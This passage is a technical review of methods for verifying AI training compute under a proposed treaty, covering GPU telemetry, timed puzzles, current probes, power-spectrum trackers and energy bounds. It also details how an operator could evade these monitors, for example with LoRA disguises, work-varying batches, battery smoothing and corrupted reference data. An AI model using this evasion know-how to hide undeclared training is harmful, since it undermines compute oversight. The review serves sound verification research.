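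Today's chips don't provide these protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters, even on an H100. The H100's confidential computing mode may not be enough either. Researchers have broken it cheaply, and Nvidia says it isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

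Shavit expected that an owner with unlimited physical access could eventually defeat a chip's security, so his scheme relies on inspectors, who would look for physical damage as well as read the records. An owner might be able to forge the records of a few chips, but most hardware attacks leave marks that are hard to hide, so the owner would risk discovery each time an inspector picked a chip at random. The same inspections could support Rahman and Tajdari's method once chips have the protections it needs.

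An outside meter can check one of the nine readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop computer's GPU with the reading from a smart plug at the wall, over 49 workloads. During ordinary work, each extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor so busy that the rest of the machine drew 180–230 W, compared with 68–80 W for ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug measured this extra power, which the GPU's counters couldn't show. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into the chip instead of using the chip's own readings.

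### Detailed profiling and timed puzzles

Engineers can get much more detail from a GPU with a profiler, a tool for finding out why software runs slowly. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use one to check the size of a model during inference. A cloud customer could use this check to confirm that it was getting the large model it had paid for. According to the team's published code (sept-usc, *Wave*), they tested the check on three Nvidia GPUs, with claimed sizes 25% above or below the true one. They also tested it on a model whose calculations had been split up to make it look smaller.

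Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE is 87–93% accurate, but that profiling adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. Continuous profiling would be impractical, because a 29-day training run would last more than a year. Spot checks would be more practical, since WAVE's published tests need only two generated tokens, but an operator could notice the slowdown and switch to permitted work until the check was over. WAVE's accuracy isn't comparable with the 98.2%, because WAVE checks a different fact from the one a training detector needs.

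Monfared and colleagues instead assume that the verifier can trust neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer comes late. Forged counters can't hide the delay, because the verifier uses its own clock and checks that the answer is correct.

The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle. Three make the GPU calculate continuously, which uses extra power and slows honest work. The fourth tests the GPU's memory. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data, 60 GB in the test on an H100. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it requests a calculation that has to read this data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes at least a third of a second longer. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, part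 of the random data no longer fitted and the delay was easy to see. Between requests the test barely slows the GPU, but the memory it fills is unavailable for honest work.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a way to detect training, but the experiments show only that it can detect when a GPU is busy or its memory is in use. All the competing AI workloads were inference, so a verifier could not tell from a late answer whether a GPU was training a model or serving users. The method would suit a rule that certain chips must stay idle better than one that permits inference and bans training. Monfared and colleagues did not set a cut-off for a late answer or calculate error rates. Their method for tying an answer to the hardware identifies only the model of GPU, so a second GPU of the same model could answer for the one under test.

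## Two experiments with a current probe on a single GPU

A verifier can measure the electricity flowing into a GPU instead of relying on the GPU's own readings or answers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists such measurements among the methods inspectors could use. Two experiments in 2026 tested this method on an Nvidia H200 NVL, both using a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil of wire that clips around a power cable.

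When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which produces a small voltage in the coil. The voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so a circuit adds it up over time to recover the current. According to Micsig's *Quick Guide RCP series Rogowski AC current probe* (2024), the coil is 1.6 mm thick and does not damage the cable or interfere with the device. The coil can't detect a steady current, and the probe in these experiments responds only to currents that fluctuate more than 34 times a second. A verifier therefore can't use it to measure the GPU's total energy use, or to put an upper limit on how much computation the GPU could have done.

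An operator who controls the GPU's software could forge its counters, but not a reading from a probe that the verifier owns and guards. The operator can change that reading only by changing the current, which means changing what the GPU is doing. To protect the probe from tampering, Baker and colleagues suggest sealed enclosures, with inspectors opening a random sample. They also want the operator to scan the probes and take some apart, because a probe could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage.

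Even a probe that works as intended might reveal too much about a model's output. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, which describes a research project for trainees in AI safety, proposes using signals such as power fluctuations to guess which tokens a model has produced. Analysing the readings inside the enclosure and sending out only alarms would reduce this risk.

### Recognising training from the current

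In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published recordings of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, running on one H200. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters; and gradient accumulation, which combines the corrections from several batches of text into one update. They also made 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU. Each of the 930 recordings lasted five seconds and contained roughly 50 million samples, taken at about 10 MHz.

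The researchers reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of them describing how the signal's strength varied with frequency. None depends on the overall size of the current, so drawing less power would not by itself cause a misclassification. One random forest then classified the work as AI or non-AI, and another classified the AI work as training or inference.

The classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly when tested on language models that it had not seen in training. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.955, where 1 is perfect. For each class,

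F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the classifier's labels for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class that the classifier finds. The reported score is the unweighted average across training, inference and non-AI work.

The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the part of each iteration that changes the parameters. Inference has no such phase. The update probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so the current becomes quieter and low frequencies dominate. Almost all the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256 lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.6%. A verifier could therefore use much slower, and probably cheaper, recording equipment.

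Every training recording contained at least one complete update. Updates can be further apart in a large run. DeepSeek-V3's came about every 20 seconds, so most five-second recordings of its training would have missed them. The inference recordings also covered only prompt reading, not token generation, which takes up much of a chatbot's work.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, 170 for each of four classes of disguise. The detection rates below are given as 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the losses in training speed come from four of the models.

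| Class of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected after learning from the other three classes | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
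| The same, with an added test for updates | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

At these speeds, an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours to train on the same number of tokens. An operator that answered paying customers' questions instead of running decoys would waste fewer GPU-hours.

LoRA was the hardest to detect because its update took up only about 1% of a recording and barely affected statistics calculated over the full five seconds. The added test looks for a single short, deep dip in the current. The researchers designed it after seeing this disguise, so the 98–100% result doesn't show how well the test would work against a new disguise. The test also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

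Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised a similar disguise only 43% of the time, but their evader could study the classifier first. Because LoRA leaves most parameters fixed, it suits further training of an existing model better than pre-training a new one. The disguise therefore threatens a limit on post-training, such as the proposed treaty's 10^23 FLOP limit, more than it threatens a limit on new frontier models.

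### Checking for the declared work

A classifier trained on disguised workloads may also flag honest ones. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Tom Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and tested them on his own recordings of an H200. The version trained on disguised workloads flagged every window in which a model was reading prompts. The other version flagged only 2.4% of these windows but completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the GPU. Kimpson used different equipment, and his rebuilt classifier scored an F1 of only 0.891 on the original data. Still, a verifier who relied on another laboratory's classifier could face similar false alarms or missed training.

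Kimpson instead asked whether the GPU was doing the work its operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach in 2024. An inspector reads the code while a chip runs approved inference, and records the chip's power draw as a reference. Later, the inspector uses only power readings to check that the chip stays close to the reference. Scher and Thiergart expected that an operator could easily fool ordinary classification, for instance by training 20% more slowly. To pass the new check, training would have to draw power like the declared work, which is harder than looking unlike training.

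Kimpson's model learns only from three permitted activities: generating tokens, reading prompts and sitting idle. He divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, much as Gargiulo and Kulp had done. His software, an isolation forest, makes random cuts through this data until each window is separate from the others. One cut might divide windows with strong low frequencies from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer cuts to separate than typical ones. The software repeats this with 500 sets of cuts and gives unusual windows a higher score, so it can flag training without any examples of it.

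Kimpson used a separate set of permitted recordings to set the threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceed. The monitor checks a new, overlapping window each second. It raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, so a single odd window doesn't trigger one.

He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one GPU running a language model with 168 million parameters. About 10 hours were permitted work, 5.5 were ordinary training, 5.3 included disguised training, and the rest were non-AI work. The disguises fell into five classes: alternating training with inference, running both at once, padding training steps, varying their timing, and capping the GPU's power. With a complete reference, the detection model flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows that contained at least one full update in every class.

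In a continuous one-day test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, 47 episodes began while an alarm was already on, and the median covers only episodes that set off a new alarm. All the episodes alternated with inference. The results for the other disguises come from recordings he used while developing the method.

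A conventional classifier, trained on examples from the same GPU, also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three alarms during 28 minutes of token generation, while Kimpson's monitor raised none, but the test was too short to rank them. His method's main advantage is that the verifier does not have to anticipate how an operator might cheat.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the method also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so changed no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

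### When the reference recording is wrong

The operator controls the GPU while the verifier records the reference, so the operator could corrupt the reference. An inspector could also forget to record something the operator had honestly declared. Kimpson tested both problems in the recordings used to train the model on what is normal and in those used to set the threshold.

| Reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on permitted work |
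|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only token generation in both sets | 164 of the 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Only token generation in the model's set; token generation and idle in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training added as 5% of the threshold set | One run that mixed training with inference missed | No extra alarms |
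| Training added as 7% of the model's set | Ordinary full fine-tuning missed | No extra alarms |

If idle time is missing from both sets, the monitor classifies it as undeclared work and raises constant alarms. The alarms make the monitor useless, but the verifier at least knows something is wrong.

If the data used to set the threshold includes idle time but the data used to fit the model doesn't, the model gives idle time a high score and the threshold rises to allow for it. Training then scores below the threshold too. An honest mistake could therefore leave the verifier with a monitor that never raises an alarm, even during training.

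Someone could deliberately corrupt the threshold with very little training. If 5% of the windows used to set the threshold contain training, it rises to about the score that training receives. In Kimpson's test, this took 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training added to about half an hour of recordings.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. This would expose the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, since it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It would not expose the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold set, which still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed training mixed with inference. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as disguised training would.

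Inspectors could also make sure the operator trains nothing while they record the reference, but this may require reading the operator's code, which an outside probe would otherwise make unnecessary. They would also have to return on several days, because the references Kimpson built from about four minutes of token generation on a single day flagged an average of 29% of the token generation he recorded on other days.

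### From one GPU to 100,000

One alarm in 8.8 hours from a single GPU would be easy to investigate. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, or about three every second.

That rate is very uncertain because the GPU was idle for about 95% of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the 28 minutes of token generation, but even a monitor with a high alarm rate could raise none in so short a time. The upper limits in this table use Kimpson's 95% bounds.

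| Permitted work on all 100,000 GPUs | Result on one GPU | Alarms an hour at the observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating tokens | No alarms in 0.475 hours | 0 | 630,000 |
| Idle | One alarm in 8.35 hours | 12,000 | 60,000 |

To be 95% confident that the whole cluster would average no more than one false alarm a day, a verifier would need about 7.2 million GPU-hours of permitted work without an alarm. That is three days of monitoring all 100,000 GPUs.

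A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for less than 0.05% of idle time. If false alarms were independent, fewer than 50 of 100,000 idle GPUs would be in alarm at any moment on average. A hidden run that reached 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would set off alarms on roughly 32,500 GPUs at once. But a legitimate software update might also affect every GPU at once, and no experiment has shown how often that would happen.

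Putting a probe on every GPU might be affordable. Saelig's *Rogowski AC Current Probes* lists similar probes at $1,048 each, or about $105 million for 100,000, not counting equipment to record and analyse the signal. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 per H100, so the probes would add about 3.5% to the cost of 100,000 GPUs. Probing a random sample would cost much less. If a run used 32,500 of the 100,000 GPUs, ten randomly placed probes would have a 98% chance of covering at least one GPU in the run, as long as the operator did not know which GPUs to avoid.

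The reference recordings could be a greater burden. Kimpson used about 1.4 hours of recordings from the same GPU that he later monitored. If every GPU needed its own reference, inspectors would have to supervise 140,000 GPU-hours of recording, and repeat it whenever the operator changed its models. One reference might work for many GPUs of the same type, but Kimpson could not test this with only one GPU. Even if it did, the method would work better for a company that steadily serves a few models than for a cloud provider whose customers change their work every hour.

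Neither experiment recorded GPUs working together. Communication between chips could make training easier to recognise, as Rahman and Tajdari found with up to eight GPUs. But large runs often divide the optimiser update among many chips, which could make the quiet phase on each chip shorter and harder to detect. Kimpson also did not test the LoRA disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, or disguises that an operator adjusts to fool the monitor.

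A developer could pass the declared-work check during reinforcement learning without disguising the work, because a GPU that only generates attempts may draw current that matches the reference for declared inference.

A verifier may also have no suitable cable to clamp the probe around. The experimenters used the H200 NVL, which Nvidia sells as a card, and clamped the probe around its auxiliary power cable. That cable does not carry the current the card draws through its slot. Large clusters more often use the SXM version, a module that takes its power from a shared circuit board, so a verifier would have to measure the current some other way. Kimpson and colleagues expect that real agreements will rarely allow such close access to the GPUs. They think meters will more likely sit on a rack or the building's power supply and take about ten readings a second.

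## A simulated test of power metering for a whole data centre

A meter on a building's power supply measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips and everything else in the building. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could still use such a meter to recognise a large training run by the run's rhythm of about one iteration a second. They used simulated power readings because they had no data centre to measure.

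### The simulated data centre

One dominant job accounts for 90% of the computing load. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the remaining 5%. The dominant job is training in half of the simulated recordings and inference in the other half, while the smaller jobs stay much the same. Because the site does some training in both cases, the verifier has to work out whether the largest job is training or inference.

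Ko and Zhu (2025) developed the model of training power for *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of grid stability. Each run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations a second (0.5–1.5 Hz). The chips draw high power for 55–80% of each iteration and about 30% less while they exchange gradients. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the rate. Because the chips work in step, one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours.

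Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference, which combines the irregular fluctuations described earlier with short bursts when users' prompts arrive. They deliberately made this load noisy, so it varies more than training does at the frequencies they search, but it has no sharp peak at any of them.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A training run that completes a steady 0.9 iterations a second produces a narrow peak at 0.9 Hz, which a verifier could find in a single spectrum of the whole recording. If the iteration rate drifts, the same variation spreads over many neighbouring frequencies and the peak becomes too low to distinguish from the noise.

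Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows the peak as it moves. The software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 frames, each 16 seconds long and overlapping the next by half. The cadence usually changes little within 16 seconds, so each frame's spectrum still has a fairly sharp peak. The software divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 narrow bins and calculates how far each one stands out:

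contrast = ln(power in the bin ÷ median power across the frame's bins).

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and one with ten times the median power has a contrast of 2.3. Each bin is compared only with others in the same frame, so a general rise in the building's power use does not look like a peak.

The software then searches for the best path through the frames, taking one bin from each:

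score = (sum of contrasts along the path − total number of bins jumped) ÷ number of frames.

Jumps are penalised because a real cadence is expected to move slowly. Suppose the training peak has ten times the median power and moves up by one bin. A path that follows it gains 2.3 and loses 1, while a path that stays put gains roughly nothing. In noise, the strongest bin moves at random, so a path that follows it loses points on almost every frame.

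The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, because it keeps only the best path to each bin in each frame. The verifier declares training if the best path's score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of the inference recordings would exceed it.

| Drift in the cadence | Detected by the line tracker | Detected by looking for a fixed peak |
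|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

For a run with one iteration a second, a drift of 0.1 Hz is a change of only 10%, well within what faulty hardware can cause. The tracker still detected 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test, which works only if the rhythm stays in step for all five minutes, never detected more than 3%, because small random differences between iterations put the rhythm out of step. A benchmark given the average spectrum of both kinds of recording detected every run, so a better tracker could gain at most four percentage points.

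The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The researchers set the threshold so that at most two of 200 inference recordings exceeded it. With a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### What the meter has to record

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and was no better than chance with one every two seconds. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, even with 20 readings a second, compared with 94% for half-second averages. When power cycles at 1 Hz, each one-second average covers one complete cycle of high and low power, so it always comes out the same.

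Two readings a second is enough only because the simulated meter records fast rhythms at false, lower frequencies, where the tracker can still find them. A meter that filters them out would need about 3.4 readings a second. Detection also requires that the wiring between the chips and the meter not suppress the cadence. In the simulation, removing half of the power swing near the cadence's frequency made almost no difference, but removing 90% or more could reduce detection to about half.

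An electricity bill is too coarse to show the rapid power swings of a training job. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If a training job draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds of every second and 70 MW for the other 0.3, it averages 91 MW. A 15-minute reading would differ from that average by at most 7 kW, depending on where in a cycle the interval began and ended. An inference job that averaged 91 MW would produce the same reading.

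*How to Catch a GPU* finds that AI sites are hard to tell from other industrial sites using only the size of the load in a utility's records. Kimpson and colleagues instead assume that the verifier already knows the site and has installed a fast, tamper-evident meter there.

Faster meters may become common for other reasons. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, issued an alert about large computing loads. The actions it calls for include high-resolution fault recording, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. These actions are not mandatory, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). A recorder that saved data only from around the time of a fault would be little use for tracking a cadence. A verifier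 would also still have to trust the recorder's owner.

### From five minutes to a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site running only its declared work would set off about three alarms a day, with a 94% chance of at least one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore designed a second test that combines the windows.

For each window, the test calculates p, the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that scored at least as high. It converts p into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiplies together the factors from all the windows so far. The factor is 5 when p is 1% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

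If the site is honest, the factors average 1, and the chance of the total passing 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the verifier watches. In the simulation, three of 2,000 honest days triggered an alarm, which is consistent with that limit. An undisguised training run could trigger an alarm within ten minutes, because each window that beats all 5,000 comparisons multiplies the total by 35, and two such windows are enough to take it past 1,000.

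At that rate, a verifier who metered every data centre above 10 MW, up to 1,325 by the estimate cited earlier, would expect about one false alarm in total. But the guarantee holds only if the simulated inference resembles real inference and false alarms in different windows are unrelated. A harmless machine with a steady rhythm could raise the score in every window for weeks. The researchers suggest setting the threshold from each site's own readings during periods without training, though a verifier would need some way to confirm that no training was taking place.

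### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator that knows the detector and its threshold. They tested eight strategies, which disturb the timing of iterations, shift the cadence, smooth the power within an iteration, or mix the run with other work. Seven could hide many windows from the fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings.

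Varying the amount of work greatly between iterations was the only strategy that worked well against the tracker. One version hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%, and neither slowed the rate at which the chips processed text. Inserting random pauses hid at most 24% of windows, and training then took 2.6 times as long.

A modified tracker, which adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second.

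Varying the work also makes the model learn less from each token, because an update based on much more text is not proportionately better. To measure this loss, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same quality, while the version that hid 73% needed only 93% more. Adjusting the training settings for the version that hid 73% reduced its extra compute to 81%.

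At the rental prices used earlier, 93% more compute would add $98–195 million to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. But the increase could be quite different for a frontier model, because the experiment used only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a billionth as much, and a standard formula had predicted 163% more compute for the version that needed 267% more.

The day-long test caught most of the disguised runs.

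| Time observed | Runs caught, version hiding 55% of windows | Runs caught, version hiding 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The last 13% were 26 of 200 runs. For 25 of them, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would probably miss them even if the verifier watched for months. Whether a run escaped detection depended on its cadence, which the simulation set at random. An operator that could choose the cadence might escape detection more than 13% of the time.

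### How the simulation compares with real power traces

There appears to be no public second-by-second recording of a whole data centre's power use that distinguishes training from inference, and Ko and Zhu could not obtain one. Their simulated traces looked similar to published traces, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them the patterns matched their experience.

The closest public evidence comes from Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, who published power readings from racks of H100s during a large production training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the tracker's range. However, they report that power swings in large jobs can come tens of seconds apart. In *EasyRider* (2026), Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues analysed a trace based on the same readings and found that its largest dips came about 22 seconds apart,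 or 0.045 Hz.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for production iterations. The tracker searches only for iterations that repeat at least once every 3.3 seconds. DeepSeek-V3, with an update about every 20 seconds, would have been far too slow for this search. The tracker might still find a faster pattern within each long iteration, but nobody has tested this.

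A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. At the lowest frequency the tracker now searches, each frame contains about five cycles. Five cycles of a 22-second rhythm would require frames of nearly two minutes, and so recordings much longer than five minutes. Changes in cooling power would also interfere, since Chaudhary and colleagues place them below 0.1 Hz.

In other respects, the simulation may make detection look harder than it is. Jensen and colleagues report that an H100's power can fall by 80% during communication, rather than the simulated 30%. The simulated inference also fluctuates like a single copy of a model, whereas a large site runs many copies whose fluctuations partly cancel out. Relative to total power, a hundred independent copies would fluctuate a tenth as much as one. But the tracker measures contrast, so steadier inference could make the small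 training jobs in the background stand out and cause false alarms. If a site has permission for some training, the tracker can't show whether a rhythm comes from a permitted run.

New datasets could help test the inference model. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports H100 power readings taken ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and uses a model to scale them up to a whole facility. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a similar method for inference, based on server measurements. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides GPU-level power recordings of fine-tuning and inference. None of these shows what a meter at the building's power supply would record when thousands of chips draw current through the same equipment.

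### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating pattern in power use, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested five such loads, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. They used three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, all of which could perfectly separate ordinary training from ordinary inference. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

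Another of the five loads performed complete training steps but discarded every update. Its power use is identical to that of real training, so no analysis of the power readings could distinguish the two. An operator hiding a training run would have no reason to create such a load, but the more ordinary loads among the five could cause an honest operator to be wrongly suspected of training.

The chip's power controller is a real example, and in measurements on an A100 it produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on different chips are not in step. Across 100,000 chips, the controllers' combined power swing would be only about 316 times that of one controller, while the swing from a synchronous training run would be 100,000 times that of one chip.

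Large batches of inference, such as running a model through a long series of tests, may also have a regular cycle. A verifier could list the known frequencies at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with the noise from their instruments. But compiling the list requires access to the site's hardware, and an operator that knew the list could run training at one of the ignored frequencies.

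### Power smoothing and storage

Data-centre owners have their own reasons to remove the rhythm that the tracker needs. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that computing loads have caused significant oscillations on the grid within seconds. A regular swing in power demand does the most harm when it matches a frequency at which the grid tends to oscillate. In a simulation of the New England grid, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated that a synchronised job on as few as 66,900 H100s could then push the grid's frequency beyond a safe limit. Changing the job's iteration time by less than a second reduced the effect more than sevenfold, so an honest developer might make such a change to protect the grid.

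| Smoothing method | Limits or cost | Likely effect on a meter at the building's power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Giving chips extra work during dips | Slows training by up to 5% and wastes energy | The tracker detected every simulated run that partly or fully filled its dips |
| Setting a minimum power level on each chip | 10.5% more energy in a simulation | Weaker rhythm, probably still visible |
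| Capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 racks | Absorb changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds | Little effect on a one-second rhythm |
| Batteries in each rack | Extra equipment and space | Could remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter |
| Batteries for the whole site | Expensive | Could remove the rhythm if the meter is on the grid side |

Energy storage is the most serious problem for the verifier. It charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they calculate, so the building draws steady power and training does not slow down. Jensen and colleagues demonstrated this with a 10 kW prototype that needs no changes to the training software. A rack of modern AI chips draws more than 100 kW, so the equipment would need to be much larger.

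Storage would have to move only 1.75 kWh in each cycle to turn the 100 MW job described above into a steady 91 MW, but it would have to absorb up to 21 MW and repeat the cycle nearly eight million times in 90 days. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, finds supercapacitors attractive for such rapid smoothing because frequent charging wears them out much less than it does batteries. Site-wide batteries are also harder to control at this speed, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls high-performance smoothing with them an open challenge.

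Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier also needs access to the racks, but it would not have to meter all of them, because every rack in a synchronous run shares the same cadence.

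Some training has no rhythm shared by all the chips. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, each group of chips would have its own rhythm, and the building's power draw would combine many weaker rhythms. The simulation also left out reinforcement learning, in which long periods of inference can separate the updates. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to explore less synchronous training because it would strain the grid less, but it would also make this kind of detection harder.

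## How much computation an energy reading can rule out

Batteries can remove the rhythm of training from a site's power draw, but the chips still use about the same total energy. Since every operation uses some energy, a meter reading should put an upper limit on how many operations the chips performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated this limit for an operator who tries to get around it, and found it loose. In the worst case, a reading cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in its declared number format.

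### Why energy is a loose guide to computation

A typical operation with 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's A100 uses about 2 picojoules (pJ), or two trillionths of a joule. If every operation used exactly that much, 10^26 operations would use about 56 gigawatt-hours, and a verifier could divide any energy reading by 2 pJ to get the number of operations.

Energy use tracks computation fairly well when nobody is cheating. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) predicted the energy use of programs on Nvidia's B200 by assuming a fixed energy per operation. The predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at most. A more detailed model, which also counted data transfers and adjusted for voltage, was off by 0.7% on average. But that model needs readings from the chip's own counters, which an operator could forge. The test programs also ran on ordinary data.

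An operator can change the energy per operation in four main ways, and a meter outside the chip shows none of them. The table gives the ratio of energy per operation between the most and least energy-intensive settings on an A100.

| What the operator changes | Ratio | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Longer numbers need more circuitry |
| Data values | 1.9 | Circuits use energy when bits change, and multiplying zeros changes few |
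| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 | Fetching data from outside the processor takes more energy |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) | Energy rises with the square of the voltage |

With the first three combined, Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ per operation. A reading of 56 gigawatt-hours could therefore correspond to between 1.0 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If the verifier knows that all the work used 16-bit numbers, which took 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, the range narrows to 0.9–1.8 × 10^26.

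Other researchers have also found that power draw depends on the data values. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and power varied by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that Gregersen and colleagues, working mainly on an A100, found power changes of nearly 40% and repeated some of their experiments on an H100.

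The small effect of memory in the table applies to programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data they fetch. Even in those programs, good engineering can save energy. Liu and colleagues rewrote a matrix multiplication for the B200 to move less data, which made it 5% faster than the best version in Nvidia's library. Both versions kept the chip at its power limit of about 1,000 W, so a meter would have given the same reading for both, although the faster one did 5% more work in the same time.

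### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator that declares how many operations it performed over some period and in which number format. The verifier has only a reading of the total energy used. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the operator did the declared work in the declared format, which the verifier has to confirm by other means. If the operator never did the declared work, it could have spent all the energy on something else, and their limit would not apply.

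They call the remaining uncertainty β (beta):

β = most undeclared operations the reading cannot exclude ÷ most operations the machine could perform in the same time, in the declared format.

Undeclared work can only add to the energy total, so the verifier becomes suspicious only if the reading is too high. It has to accept any total that an honest operator could have reached by doing the declared work in the most expensive way. An operator that does the declared work cheaply can spend the difference on hidden work. It gains a little more from overhead, the power a chip draws regardless of how much it calculates, because the verifier doesn't know exactly how high this was. As a share of the machine's capacity, the spare energy pays for

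energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP ÷ (r_hidden × F).

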